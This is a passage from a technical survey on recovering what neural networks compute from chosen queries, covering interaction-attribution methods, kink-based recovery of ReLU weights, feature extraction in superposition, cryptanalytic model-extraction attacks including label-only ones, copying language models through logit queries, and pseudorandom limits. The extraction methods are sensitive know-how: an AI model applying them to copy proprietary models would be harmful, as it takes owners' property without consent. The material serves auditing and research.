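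*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduced the number of model runs by a factor of about ten by also assuming that important interactions are usually hierarchical, meaning that if three words interact strongly, pairs of those words usually do too. In samples from a sentiment task and an image-captioning task, removing one feature from one of the strongest interactions left another of the strongest interactions more than 80 per cent of the time. ProxySPEX fits an ensemble of decision trees to the model's outputs and extracts the interactions from the trees. About 200 coefficients were enough to match the accuracy of the full ensemble. But the trees performed poorly in simulations with isolated five-way parities, because they choose one split at a time and so have the same weakness as greedy feature selection.

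The same method applies to a model's components. Butler and colleagues switched off random subsets of the 96 attention heads in three layers of Llama 3.1 8B and recorded its accuracy on 120 history questions. After 5,000 runs, they used ProxySPEX to choose which heads to remove, and the pruned models did better on new questions than models pruned by scoring each head separately. This summary covers a whole task instead of one prompt, but it requires access to the model's internals and doesn't explain what any head computes.

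*Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) introduced ProxySHAP, which makes the extraction step faster. ProxySPEX's running time can grow as 4 to the power of the tree depth, whereas ProxySHAP's is polynomial. ProxySHAP had lower errors than ProxySPEX across 54 data sets and can handle more than 1,000 features. It can also estimate and correct the interactions that the trees miss, but this correction becomes noisy when many features interact. For interactions among three of 100 features, it needs far more than 10,000 model runs. Thies and colleagues recommend the correction mainly for fewer than 30 features.

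All these methods rely on sparsity, and Kang and colleagues acknowledge that SPEX can fail without it. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) provides separate evidence that a few interactions dominate in several language models, but the evidence comes from only 20 inputs per model and data set. Even where sparsity holds, a sparse summary for each prompt does not give a sparse summary of the whole model, because different prompts can involve different interactions.

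### Which summaries are affordable

With label queries, it takes little computation to find out what a function responds to if its behaviour is concentrated in a few Fourier terms. Finding the shortest description still takes a lot of computation, even when the investigator knows the whole function.

| Summary | Cost | What makes it feasible |
|---|---|---|
| One parity on n bits | n + 1 queries, or a few thousand for 100 bits with some errors | The network follows the parity on well over 75 per cent of inputs |
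| All heavy parities | Polynomial in n and 1/(smallest coefficient sought) | Heavy coefficients exist, and the inputs are uniform or independent |
| Best list of k features | Four times as many queries for each additional yes-or-no feature | The list is short and the features are independent |
| Accurate predictor for a function with a small tree | Polynomial | The inputs are uniform |
| Tree close to the smallest size | NP-hard in general, almost polynomial for uniform inputs | The inputs are uniform |
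| Interactions between the words of one prompt | Thousands to tens of thousands of model runs | Few interactions matter, each involves few words, and for ProxySPEX they are hierarchical |

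## Which shallow networks can be recovered by choosing the inputs?

If a network returns exact numbers, an investigator who chooses the inputs can sometimes recover its weights. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so its gradient changes only where a unit switches on or off. The investigator can calculate the unit's weights from that change.

### Recovery from kinks

Suppose an investigator has label queries to this network but does not know the formula:

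f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ + 2x₂ − 1) − 3·ReLU(2x₁ − x₂)

They move along the line x₂ = 0 and estimate the gradient at each point from a few nearby outputs.

| Part of the line | Output on the line | Gradient |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ below 0 | 0 | (0, 0) |
| x₁ between 0 and 1 | −6x₁ | (−6, 3) |
| x₁ above 1 | −5x₁ − 1 | (−5, 5) |

The output has kinks at x₁ = 0 and x₁ = 1. At the first kink the gradient jumps by (−6, 3), which is one unit's weight vector, (2, −1), multiplied by its output weight, −3. At the second kink it jumps by (1, 2), the weights of the other unit. Units that do not switch contribute the same gradient on both sides of a kink, so they cancel out of the difference. The position of a kink gives the bias. The second unit's boundary passes through (1, 0), so x₁ + 2x₂ + b is zero there, and b is −1.

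Binary search finds the kinks quickly. If the gradient at the left end of an interval differs from the gradient at the midpoint, there is a kink in the left half. Halving an interval of length 10 twenty times narrows it to about 0.00001. Setting the formulas on either side of the kink equal then gives its exact position. For example, −6x₁ = −5x₁ − 1 gives x₁ = 1.

The jump (−6, 3) could still come from either −ReLU(6x₁ − 3x₂), which switches on as x₁ increases, or −ReLU(−6x₁ + 3x₂), which switches off. The output weight is negative in both cases, because the slope along the line falls from 0 to −6 and only a unit with a negative output weight bends the function downwards. The investigator can guess which side is on. Since ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z, a wrong guess changes the function only by a linear term. If they wrongly choose −ReLU(−6x₁ + 3x₂), subtracting both recovered units from f leaves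 −6x₁ + 3x₂. Three more queries measure this remainder, and adding it back gives the right function everywhere.

### One hidden layer

In 2018, Milli and colleagues proved that this approach works for networks without biases whose weight vectors are linearly independent, so they can't have more hidden units than inputs. Their algorithm draws a random line and repeats the binary search until it has found one kink for each unit. Two kinks on such a line are rarely close together. For two units with perpendicular weights, the chance that their kinks are within a millionth of each other is below 0.05 per cent.

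For a network with d inputs and h hidden units, the number of gradient queries grows as h·log h and the number of label queries as dh·log h. The number of gradient queries is close to the minimum, because the network has about dh weights and each gradient contains only d numbers. To find out on which side of its boundary each hidden unit is active, Milli and colleagues query h points and their opposites and solve 2h linear equations. The solution is unique because the weight vectors are linearly independent.

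They also tested a simpler method that has no such guarantee but doesn't depend on the network's architecture. It trains a new model to match the target's gradients, just as one would normally train it to match labels. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, two standard collections of small images, this took orders of magnitude fewer queries than training on labels. A company that publishes gradients to explain its model's decisions could therefore be letting others copy the model.

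Many networks have more hidden units than inputs, so their weight vectors cannot be independent. Binary search can then fail. Sitan Chen, Adam Klivans and Raghu Meka illustrate this in *Efficiently Learning Any One Hidden Layer ReLU Network From Queries* with a network of three units on a single input:

F(x) = ReLU(x − a) + ReLU(x − a − w) − ReLU(2x − 2a − w)

F is zero everywhere except between a and a + w, where it rises to w/2 and falls back to zero. The gradient is zero at both ends of a long interval and almost certainly at its midpoint, so the search cannot determine which half contains the bump. Any method can need about 10,000 queries to find a bump of width 0.001 in an interval of length 10, because every query outside the bump returns zero. Therefore, no fixed number of queries is enough to recover the exact weights of every network.

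Chen, Klivans and Meka instead aim for a small mean squared error on normally distributed inputs. A bump of width 0.01 contributes less than one ten-millionth to this error, so an approximation can omit it. They prove that kinks lie this close together only when the network contains a group of very similar units, and that a much smaller network can approximate such a group. Their algorithm divides a random line into short equal intervals and compares the gradients at the midpoints. The differences give candidate units, and linear regression finds a weighted sum of them that approximates the target.

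Choosing the inputs makes it possible to recover every ReLU network with one hidden layer, including networks with biases and any number of units. The number of queries and the running time are polynomial in the input dimension, the number of units, the inverse of the permitted error, and the largest sizes of the weights and biases. The dependence on weight size is unavoidable, because large enough weights can make even a very narrow bump in the output tall enough to affect the average error.

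The algorithm also covers the networks with output weights of both signs that are hard to learn from correlational queries.

### Exact recovery and a second hidden layer

*An Exact Poly-Time Membership-Queries Algorithm for Extracting a Three-Layer ReLU Network* (Daniely and Granot, 2021) gives an algorithm that recovers the function exactly, but only for networks in general position. General position requires, among other things, that no two pieces of the function along a coordinate axis follow the same linear formula. This excludes the bump, which is zero on both sides. Randomly chosen weights have probability zero of producing a network that is not in general position, and adding a random number of at most 2⁻ᵈ to each weight will almost certainly put any network in general position. Daniely and Granot argue that because training starts from random weights, it is likely to end in general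 position, although later pruning could undo this.

For a network with d inputs and one hidden layer of h units, the number of label queries grows as h·(d + log(1/δ)), where δ measures how far the network is from violating the conditions. The term h·d is the number of weights in the hidden layer, which is 20,000 for 100 inputs and 200 hidden units. Their method of adding back a linear remainder removes the need for independent weight vectors.

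Their second algorithm handles many networks with two hidden layers. It first works out which layer each kink comes from. A first-layer unit's boundary is a flat hyperplane across the whole input space, but a second-layer unit's boundary bends wherever it crosses a first-layer boundary, because the unit's inputs change there. The algorithm therefore extends each boundary it finds as a hyperplane, past each of the others, and checks whether the kink is still there. If the kink is missing at any of these points, the boundary belongs to the second layer.

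Once the algorithm knows the first layer, it can compute an input that produces any chosen set of non-negative first-layer outputs. It can then directly query the rest of the network, which has only one hidden layer. This requires that the first hidden layer has no more units than there are inputs, and that the network's output always responds to a change in any first-layer output. Most networks meet the second condition if the second hidden layer is at least 3.5 times as wide as the first. With 100 inputs, for example, the layers could have 100 and 350 units. The number of queries and the running time are polynomial.

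*Beyond Overparameterization* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) recovers all the weights of deeper networks from label queries, but only if the units raise their inputs to an even power of at least four, the layers get narrower, and all weights after the first layer are non-negative. The number of queries is polynomial in the number of inputs, with an exponent that grows roughly as the square of the depth.

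Methods based on kinks need very accurate outputs. Suppose the network in the first example rounds its output to three decimal places and the investigator estimates slopes from inputs 0.001 apart. Each slope can then be wrong by as much as 1, which is as much as the slope in the first coordinate changes at x₁ = 1. Spacing the inputs farther apart reduces this error but makes it more likely that another kink falls between them. Daniely and Granot acknowledge that limited precision may prevent reconstruction, and Rolnick and Kording (2019) note in *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* that a network's owner could defeat the paper's kink-based method by adding noise to the outputs.

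### Feature directions in superposition

Many activation functions have no kinks. The sigmoid, for example, rises smoothly from 0 to 1. Liu (2025), in *Provably Extracting the Features from a General Superposition*, gives an algorithm that does not depend on kinks. Its target has the form

f(x) = σ₁(v₁·x) + … + σₙ(vₙ·x)

Each vᵢ is a feature direction of length 1, and each response σᵢ is an unknown function of the input's position along that direction. The features may be in superposition, meaning that n exceeds the number of dimensions. Every network with one hidden layer has this form, because each hidden unit responds to a single weighted sum of the inputs.

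The algorithm uses the Fourier transform, which describes a function as a combination of waves. Each wave has a frequency vector that gives the direction in which it oscillates and how fast. A response to v·x stays constant when x moves perpendicular to v, so all its waves oscillate along v. Their frequency vectors therefore lie on the line through the origin in the direction v. The transform of the whole sum lies on n such lines, one for each feature. Here is an example with four features in three dimensions:

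f(x) = sin(2x₁ + x₂ + 2x₃) + sin(x₁ − 2x₂ + 2x₃) + sin(2x₁ − 2x₂ − x₃) + sin(2x₁ + 2x₂ + x₃)

The first term has frequency vectors (2, 1, 2) and (−2, −1, −2), so its feature direction is (2/3, 1/3, 2/3). A more complicated response would have many frequencies along the same line. Lines for different feature directions meet only at the origin, so a nonzero frequency can lie on only one of them, even when there are more lines than dimensions.

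Liu finds the lines by adapting the Goldreich–Levin search to continuous space. The algorithm tries a fine grid of values for the first two coordinates of the frequency vector. For each pair, it looks for values of the third coordinate at which the function has noticeable Fourier weight, then does the same for the fourth, and so on. In the example, if the first two coordinates are 2 and 1, it finds weight only where the third is 2.

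This search would be slow if the number of candidates multiplied at every step, which could happen if several lines had the same first two coordinates, as they would if the function also contained sin(2x₁ + x₂ − 2x₃). Liu avoids this by first rotating the coordinate axes at random. Then, with high probability, any choice of the first two coordinates away from the origin is close to at most one line, so at most one candidate survives each later step.

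The algorithm estimates the weight near a frequency vector v from pairs of queries. Apart from a constant factor, the weight is

E[ f(x − Δ/2)·f(x + Δ/2)·cos(v·Δ)·exp(−|Δ|²/4ℓ²) ]

Here x is drawn from a wide bell curve, and the shift Δ is random in the coordinates that the search has reached and zero in the others. For a single feature sin(w·x), the product of its values at the two inputs averages to about ½cos(w·Δ) over x. Multiplying by cos(v·Δ) and averaging over Δ then gives nearly zero unless v matches w or −w in the coordinates reached so far.

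Liu multiplies f by a second bell curve, of width ℓ, because the Fourier transform might not exist otherwise. The multiplication blurs each line into a tube about 1/ℓ wide. The tubes overlap near the origin, so the search excludes that region. Once it has the directions, the algorithm measures the transform along each line and inverts it to recover the responses. For responses that grow without limit, such as ReLUs, it first recovers the slopes of a slightly smoothed version of f and then integrates them.

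Liu's theorem has three main conditions:

- **Smoothness:** no response may change by more than L per unit of distance, since an arbitrarily steep response could do anything between two queries.
- **Separation:** the sine of the angle between any two feature directions must be at least γ. Otherwise, two features with opposite responses could nearly cancel each other.
- **Noise:** every answer to a query must be within a small error of f, and this error must be below the inverse of a polynomial in the other quantities.

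Under these conditions, the algorithm returns a sum of features that is accurate to within a chosen error at every input within distance R of the origin. The number of queries and the running time are polynomial in d, n, L, R, 1/γ and the inverse of the error. Unlike a bound on average error, this guarantee also covers rare inputs within that distance.

The algorithm also finds every direction whose response differs noticeably from a straight line. No algorithm could do this for linear responses, because a function such as x₁ + x₂ could be the sum of two features along the axes or a single feature along the diagonal with response √2·t. The Fourier weight of a linear response is concentrated at the origin, where all the lines meet, so it does not identify a direction. The algorithm can still recover the function, because it can learn the linear part as a whole.

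The noise limit is polynomial, but the constants in the proof make it extremely strict. For bounded responses, the search for directions requires noise below Δ²/(10⁶·ℓ¹⁰), where Δ is now the desired accuracy of the directions and ℓ is at least 20(R + L)/Δ. With Δ = 0.1, L = 1 and R = 2, ℓ is at least 600 and the noise must be below about 2 × 10⁻³⁶, far less than the rounding error of 64-bit arithmetic. In 100 dimensions, the search would start from more than 10¹⁷ grid points. Liu did not try to optimise the constants and reports no experiments, so it is unclear how well a practical version would work.

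### Does superposition prevent identification?

Many interpretability researchers regard superposition as a basic obstacle to finding a model's features. Liu concludes that individual features can be identified even in superposition, as long as their responses are nonlinear. The theorem supports this for functions that sum separate responses to each feature, but features inside a language model may not combine so simply.

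One difficulty is that features can interact. Suppose a network's output is the product of two features, x₁ and x₂. This product is also a sum of two separate responses:

x₁x₂ = ¼(x₁ + x₂)² − ¼(x₁ − x₂)²

If the squares continue as straight lines outside the range of interest, their slopes stay bounded and the function satisfies Liu's conditions. The algorithm would then return the two diagonals as the feature directions. These directions are unique given the additive form, but they need not match the concepts a person would use, which might be x₁ and x₂ themselves.

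Liu also assumes that the investigator knows the space in which the features are directions and can query any point in it. For a language model, this space would usually be the activations of a hidden layer, not the input text. The investigator would have to overwrite the activations, often with values that no text produces, and the output of the later layers would have to be approximately a sum of separate responses to the feature directions. Even then, the algorithm would find only directions that affect the output nonlinearly. It would miss a direction that encodes whether a text is in French if the chosen output did not depend on it. The theorem shows that superposition alone does not make features unidentifiable, but it does not show that researchers can identify the features of a deep language model.

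### Free choice and fixed pools

The algorithms in this section can query any input. In practice, an auditor may only be able to choose queries from a fixed collection of inputs, such as past loan applications. *Robust Regression of General ReLUs with Queries* (Diakonikolas, Kane and Ma, 2026) shows that this restriction can make recovery harder even for a single ReLU.

Let p be the fraction of Gaussian inputs on which the unit is on. If p is small, most random inputs return zero and reveal little. An investigator who can choose the inputs can try random ones until one turns the unit on, which takes about 1/p queries. About d more queries near that input also return non-zero outputs, which give linear equations that determine the weights. The total is about 1/p + d queries.

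With a fixed pool of random inputs, the investigator cannot search near the first input that turns the unit on. Random points in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular, so the pool contains no close neighbours. The investigator must find about d such inputs separately, using about 1/p queries for each. Diakonikolas, Kane and Ma prove that this takes about d/p queries, apart from logarithmic factors, unless the pool is superpolynomially large. If the input has 1,000 dimensions and the unit is on for one input in 1,000, the investigator needs about 2,000 queries when choosing inputs freely and about a million when using a pool. This gap exists even when all the outputs are exact.

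If the outputs are exact, an investigator can avoid the 1/p search by querying two points very far from the origin in opposite directions, because the unit will almost certainly be on at one of them. This shortcut fails if the outputs at all distant inputs are changed to zero. Such inputs hardly ever occur under the bell curve, so the change has almost no effect on the average error. The investigator then has to look for the unit among ordinary inputs, and Diakonikolas, Kane and Ma prove that this takes close to 1/p queries, however they are chosen. Their algorithm nearly matches this bound. It works even when the outputs contain arbitrary errors, and it finds a ReLU whose error is within a constant factor of the best possible, plus a small chosen amount.

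## How much of a deep network or a language model can be recovered?

An investigator who knows a network's first hidden layer can treat that layer's output as a new input space and look for the second layer there. Suppose the first layer computes h₁ = ReLU(x₁) and h₂ = ReLU(x₂), and the second layer contains the unit ReLU(h₁ + 2h₂ − 2). In the original input space, this unit's boundary has three straight pieces: x₁ = 2 where x₂ is negative, x₁ + 2x₂ = 2 where both inputs are positive, and x₂ = 1 where x₁ is negative.

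The investigator might find kinks at (2, −3), (1, 0.5) and (−4, 1), which do not lie on a line. But the first layer maps these points to (2, 0), (1, 0.5) and (0, 1), which all lie on the line h₁ + 2h₂ = 2. This line gives the second-layer unit's weights and bias up to a common factor. Once the investigator has the whole second layer, the third layer's boundaries become straight in the same way, and the investigator can repeat the method for each later layer.

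The common factor can be negative, so the investigator still has to work out on which side of its boundary each unit is active. A wrong guess adds a linear term, and in a deep network it also gives the wrong coordinates for the next layer. The investigator can also learn from a kink only about the earlier units that are active there. For example, h₂ is zero at (2, −3), so the kink there can't be used to find the weight of h₂.

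### From exact scores to class labels

In *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020) treated a network's weights like the secret key of a cipher and recovered them layer by layer from exact outputs. For all pixel values between 0 and 1, their copy of a digit classifier gave outputs within about 0.00000004 of the original's. Their method tried combinations of signs for the units in a layer, so its running time grew exponentially with the number of units in the layer.

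*Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2023) made the running time polynomial. Its method moves the input across a unit's boundary and compares how fast the output changes on each side, because the output tends to change faster where the unit is on. But in *Navigating the Deep* (2025), Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues point out that its largest experiment started with weights already known up to sign. The earlier methods could not get past the third hidden layer when run from start to finish. Some kinks from deeper layers looked like kinks of the layer under attack, and the available kinks often did not determine all the weights.

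Liu and colleagues fixed much of this and recovered most of two networks with eight hidden layers. They found more than 99.6 per cent of the weights that can affect the output, but on about a quarter of inputs, at least one missing weight affected the output. In one network, a single missing weight affected the output on 11 per cent of inputs, and none of the kinks of the unit it feeds could reveal it. The same thing happens in a small network with h₁ = ReLU(x) and h₂ = ReLU(x − 3). The unit ReLU(h₁ + 5h₂ − 2) switches on at x = 2, where h₂ is off, so the kink does not reveal the weight 5, although this weight affects the output for every x above 3.

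Many services return only a class label, such as "dog" or "car", so an attacker can locate only the decision boundary, where the label changes. The decision boundary is flat until it crosses a unit's boundary, where it bends. The attacker follows the decision boundary using binary searches and records the bends. With three inputs, each bend is a line within the unit's boundary plane, and two different lines determine the plane.

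*Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2024) gave the first attack of this kind, but finding the signs still took exponential time. Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues (2024), in *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting*, note that its experiments covered at most four hidden units. They found a way to recover the signs in polynomial time by walking along the decision boundary in both directions from a bend. On the side where the unit that causes the bend is on, the inputs to later units change about 1.2 times as fast on average, so the next bend caused by a later unit usually comes sooner. A majority vote over many bends gives the sign. They tested the method on a network with 935,370 parameters, but they attacked each layer as if they had already recovered the earlier ones, calculated slopes from the weights, and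 did not count the time needed to sort the bends by unit.

*End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (Ito, Miura and Todo, 2026) carried out the whole attack on trained networks using only labels. Ito, Miura and Todo found each unit's sign by comparing its recovered direction with the directions of the decision boundary on either side of each bend, which took no extra queries. They recovered every unit that was on for more than 1 per cent of random inputs. The copies almost always gave the same label as the originals, but the test inputs were random noise, not images of digits or clothes.

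| Year and source | Output available | Hidden units | Queries or computing time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020, Carlini and colleagues | Exact score | 128 in one layer | 3 million queries | All weights, almost exactly |
| 2023, *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* | Exact scores | 256 in each of eight layers | 30 minutes on 256 processor cores | Signs only |
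| 2024, Carlini and colleagues | Class label | 256 in each of three layers, 64 in a fourth | About 25 hours on 256 cores, with some steps left out | Each layer, given the earlier ones |
| 2025, Liu and colleagues | Exact scores | 8 in each of eight layers | 300 million and 930 million queries | No missing weight matters on 73–75 per cent of inputs |
| 2026, Ito and colleagues | Class label | 16 in each of four or six layers | 5 billion or 106 billion queries | Same label on 98.5–100 per cent of random inputs |

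All these attacks target fully connected ReLU networks. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026) adds that they typically rely on 64-bit arithmetic, so they do not work on the larger image networks it studies, which use 16-bit arithmetic.

### Units that are almost always on

The claim that these attacks take polynomial time assumes that an attacker can find every unit's boundary with polynomially many queries. Ito, Miura and Todo (2025), in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, tested this assumption on networks with 20 layers and 256 units in each hidden layer. They trained five on MNIST, with an average accuracy of 94.7 per cent, and five on Fashion-MNIST, a similar collection of clothing images, with an average accuracy of 84.8 per cent.

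They then measured how often each unit was on for random inputs. The lowest probability that any unit in a layer was on fell exponentially with depth, and so did the lowest probability that any unit was off. In a search that collected a million bends, the share belonging to each unit was roughly proportional to 2p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the unit is on. A unit that is off for one input in a billion would therefore turn up about 250 million times less often than one that is on half the time.

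An attacker can ignore a unit that is always off, because it contributes nothing, but leaving out a unit that is always on distorts everything recovered after it, because that unit still feeds the next layer. Ito and colleagues left out one such unit in the ninth layer and then tried to recover the tenth. Collecting more bends reduced the error at first, but the error soon levelled off. The remaining error was smaller in wider networks, roughly in inverse proportion to the width for MNIST and somewhat faster for Fashion-MNIST, but an attacker cannot change the width.

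The exponential growth has been measured but not proved, and only for searches that start from random inputs. A better search might make the units switch more often. Depth also matters. Ito and colleagues found no always-on units in the much smaller networks they attacked in 2026, and they report that the 2023 attack found none in its network with eight hidden layers. The assumption therefore seems reasonable for some networks of moderate depth, but not for the 20-layer ones.

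### Recovering behaviour without the hidden units

Ito and colleagues deal with always-on units by recovering their combined effect on the next layer. The ReLU of an always-on unit does nothing, so the unit's weights merge with those of the next layer. Suppose that an earlier layer outputs z₁ and z₂, which cannot be negative because they come from ReLUs. The next layer contains two units that are always on:

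a = ReLU(z₁ + 5) and b = ReLU(z₂ + 5)

The layer after that uses them only in the sums 2a + 3b − 27 and a − b, which equal 2z₁ + 3z₂ − 2 and z₁ − z₂. Another network could instead contain the units

a′ = ReLU(z₁ + z₂) and b′ = ReLU(z₂)

and use the sums 2a′ + b′ − 2 and a′ − 2b′. These have exactly the same values. The two networks agree on every input, so no number of queries can distinguish them. Yet a responds only to z₁, while a′ responds to both z₁ and z₂.

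Cross-layer extraction, a method from Ito and colleagues, uses the bends of units in the following layer to find combinations such as 2z₁ + 3z₂. With enough of these, it recovers the space spanned by the always-on units' weight vectors, but not the individual vectors. The copy can replace the always-on units with units that have no ReLUs and use any weight vectors spanning the same space. In tests on networks with 1, 2 and 13 always-on units in the fourth layer, the method found the right number of units each time and recovered the space to within an angle of about 10⁻⁸. These tests assumed that the attacker could locate bends without numerical error.

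The copy is correct as long as every unit the attacker classified as always on or always off stays that way. If there are 20 such units and each changes state for at most one random input in a million, the copy is wrong on at most 20 inputs in a million. An auditor could use it to predict nearly all of the network's outputs. But someone who studied the copy's hidden units to learn how the original works could reach false conclusions, such as that one unit combines z₁ and z₂ when no unit in the original does. The copy is also unreliable on the rare inputs that make a seemingly constant unit change state, and these could include the failures an auditor is looking for.

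### Multi-layer polynomial networks

Tang and colleagues study networks whose units raise their input to an even power. Such a unit is not linear over any range of inputs, so the problem of always-on units does not arise. The weights after the first layer are non-negative, which makes the output a convex function of the input. The inputs whose output is at most a chosen value therefore form a convex region, and a random walk can sample points evenly from it.

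Even powers also make the function symmetric, so changing the sign of any one unit's input in a layer leaves the output unchanged. As a result, the products of different units' inputs average to zero over the whole region. The algorithm calculates one matrix from the positions of the sampled points and another from the slopes at those points, then uses both to find the direction of each unit's weights.

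To query the next layer directly, the algorithm has to find an input that produces any chosen values in the layers it has already recovered. This can require taking even roots of negative numbers, so it uses inputs with complex coordinates. It cannot query complex inputs directly. Because the function is a polynomial, though, it can calculate the output at a complex input from several real queries.

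The guarantee also requires that the network have no biases and that its layers get narrower. The weight vectors within a layer must not be close to linearly dependent, and every unit must noticeably influence the next layer. In all but the last hidden layer, the units must differ by a minimum amount in a quantity that the algorithm uses to separate them. Some restrictions are unavoidable because, under cryptographic assumptions, there are constant-depth networks that no efficient algorithm can learn, even from chosen inputs.

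With L layers of weights, the exponent in the number of queries is roughly L², whereas fitting a general polynomial of the same degree would take an exponent of kᴸ⁻¹, where k is the power that each unit uses. With k = 4 and L = 5, these exponents are 25 and 256. The exponent therefore need not grow exponentially with depth for these networks, but the method is still impractical for deep ones, because even ten inputs would require about 10²⁵ queries.

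### Logit rank

Language models contain attention, which is not piecewise linear, so methods based on kinks do not directly apply. Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025), in *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank*, mention an attack that recovered the last layer of a closed commercial model. They aim only to reproduce the whole model's behaviour.

They treat a language model as a probability distribution over sequences of tokens, the words or parts of words that it processes. This distribution can be described by a huge table. Each row is a history, the beginning of a text, and each column is a possible continuation followed by one candidate for the next token. Each entry is the log probability the model gives that token after the history and continuation, minus the average log probability over all tokens. If the columns cover all continuations up to a certain length,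 a single row contains everything needed to generate the next stretch of text.

If the entries for history A in four columns are 2, 0, 1 and −1, those for history B are 0, 2, 1 and 1, and those for history C are 1, 1, 1 and 0, then C's row is the average of the other two. The rank of a table is the smallest number of its rows that can produce all the others as weighted sums. A language model has logit rank d if no such table has a rank above d. Anyone who knows the weights for C can calculate the model's scores after C by querying it only on A and B. In earlier work, the same researchers used this method to generate responses to a prompt by querying a model only on unrelated prompts.

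That earlier work found that the tables of a wide range of language models are close to low rank. Golowich and colleagues examined one model, OLMo2-1b, in more detail, building a table from 4,000 histories and 4,000 continuations of 1 to 20 tokens, all generated by the model. They then approximated the table with tables of ranks between 5 and 500. The average error was almost the same for tables with a half or a quarter of the entries, which suggests it would also stay about the same for much larger ones.

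But the error falls slowly as the rank d rises, roughly in proportion to 1/d⁰·¹. Going from rank 5 to rank 500 reduces it by only about 37 per cent, and halving it requires increasing the rank about a thousandfold.

### Learning a language model from logit queries

A low-rank model can still be hard to learn from samples of its text. For example, a model might write random bits and then add a final bit that usually equals the parity of a hidden subset of them. It only has to keep track of one running parity to generate this text. Golowich and colleagues note that models of rank 2 can represent such noisy parities, which researchers believe no efficient algorithm can learn from samples.

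They therefore allow logit queries, which return the score of every possible next token after any text the investigator chooses. Many commercial services offer similar queries. With logit queries, the investigator can find the hidden subset by flipping one bit at a time.

Golowich and colleagues proved that an algorithm can learn any model of approximately low logit rank from such queries, in time polynomial in the rank, the vocabulary size and the length of the text. The algorithm looks for a short list of histories whose rows can be combined with weights to approximate the others, then works out how those weights change as the text gets longer. Small errors could multiply with each token, so it uses linear programming to keep the weights from growing too large.

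The theorem requires the error of the rank-d approximation to be at most 1/dᶜ for some large constant C. Even if C were 1, the permitted error would fall a hundredfold between rank 5 and rank 500, while the measured error falls by 37 per cent. The guarantee therefore does not cover OLMo2-1b as measured, although the theorem and the experiment use the same kind of average error.

A simplified version of the algorithm produced a working copy of TinyStories-8M, a very small model that writes children's stories. With rank 4,000, the copy wrote readable but odd sentences, such as "He was very upset, but he still soundly looked down the newspaper".

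The theorem measures accuracy by the largest difference between the probabilities that the copy and the original give to any set of texts. This guarantee is strong for typical text but weak for phrases the original almost never writes. The copy could respond to those phrases in a completely different way.

### Why the copy is not an explanation

The learned copy belongs to a class of models that can represent exactly the distributions of low logit rank. Its state is a list x of d numbers. To choose the next token, the copy multiplies x by a matrix B to get the scores. After writing token y, it multiplies x by a matrix A_y to get the new state. The matrices can also depend on the position in the text.

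This design is much simpler than a transformer, the attention-based architecture of most language models, but its description is not necessarily shorter. At rank 4,000, each token in the vocabulary has its own matrix A_y with 16 million entries, about twice the number of weights in TinyStories-8M.

The numbers in the state also have no fixed meaning. For any invertible matrix M, replacing x with Mx, A_y with M·A_y·M⁻¹ and B with B·M⁻¹ leaves every output unchanged. A number that seems to track the mood of a story in one version could be mixed with many others in another. The state doesn't have to correspond to any layer or feature direction in the original model, because the algorithm uses only the model's scores. Researchers might find the copy's linear updates easier to analyse than a transformer, but studying its internal steps would not show them how the original produces the same text.

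## When do even freely chosen inputs fail?

Label queries recover every ReLU network with one hidden layer to a small average error, and they quickly reveal parities that averages miss. They can fail on deeper networks for two reasons. First, a network's outputs can look random to anyone who doesn't know its weights, so no feasible computation can predict new outputs from past answers. The proof of this depends on cryptographic assumptions. Second, a network can behave a certain way on so few inputs that the queries almost never include one. A simple counting argument shows how hard it is to rule out such rare behaviour.

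### Pseudorandom functions

A pseudorandom function is a family of functions, one for each value of a secret key, that anyone with the key can compute quickly. Oded Goldreich, Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali introduced the idea in 1986. They defined it using a game between a player and a referee, who starts by flipping a coin. On heads, the referee picks a random key s and answers every query x with f_s(x). On tails, the referee answers each new query with a fair coin flip and gives the same answer if the query is repeated. The player can choose each query based on earlier answers, and finally guesses how the first coin landed. The family is pseudorandom if no polynomial-time player can guess correctly noticeably more than half of the time, meaning by a margin of at least the inverse of some polynomial in the length of the key.

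Moni Naor and Omer Reingold built such a family from modular arithmetic. The key is a list of whole numbers a₀, a₁, …, aₙ. To compute the function, multiply a₀ by every aᵢ whose bit is on, raise a fixed number g to that power, and take the remainder after division by a prime p. With p = 23, g = 2 and the key (3, 5, 7), the results are:

| Input | Power of 2 | Remainder |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 3 | 8 |
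| (1, 0) | 3 × 5 = 15 | 16 |
| (0, 1) | 3 × 7 = 21 | 12 |
| (1, 1) | 3 × 5 × 7 = 105 | 18 |

Real versions use much larger numbers and reduce the result to a single bit. Their security proof relies on the decisional Diffie–Hellman assumption that, given gᵃ and gᵇ for secret a and b, no efficient algorithm can tell gᵃᵇ from a random power of g.

This definition is demanding because the player can choose the queries. Learning with rounding, for example, appears to be hard from random examples but is easy with chosen inputs. Suppose the secret is (37, 81), the modulus is 100 and the labels are rounded to the nearest ten. The input (1, 0) gives 37, which rounds to 40. The input (10, 0) gives 370, whose remainder is 70, so the first secret number must end in 7. The only number that ends in 7 and rounds to 40 is 37. Two more queries reveal 81. Qian's lattice-based hardness result also covers only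 random examples.

### Why a learner would win the game

Suppose a learner makes polynomially many label queries to f_s and returns a program that predicts the output on new random inputs with 60 per cent accuracy. A player can run this learner on the referee's answers and then test the program on 1,000 fresh inputs. About 600 predictions will be right if the referee is using a key, but only about 500 if the referee is flipping coins, because the new answers are then independent of the old ones. The player can guess "key" whenever more than 550 predictions are right and lose fewer than one game in 1,000. Therefore, no such learner can exist for a pseudorandom function. Chen and colleagues trace this argument to Valiant's 1984 paper.

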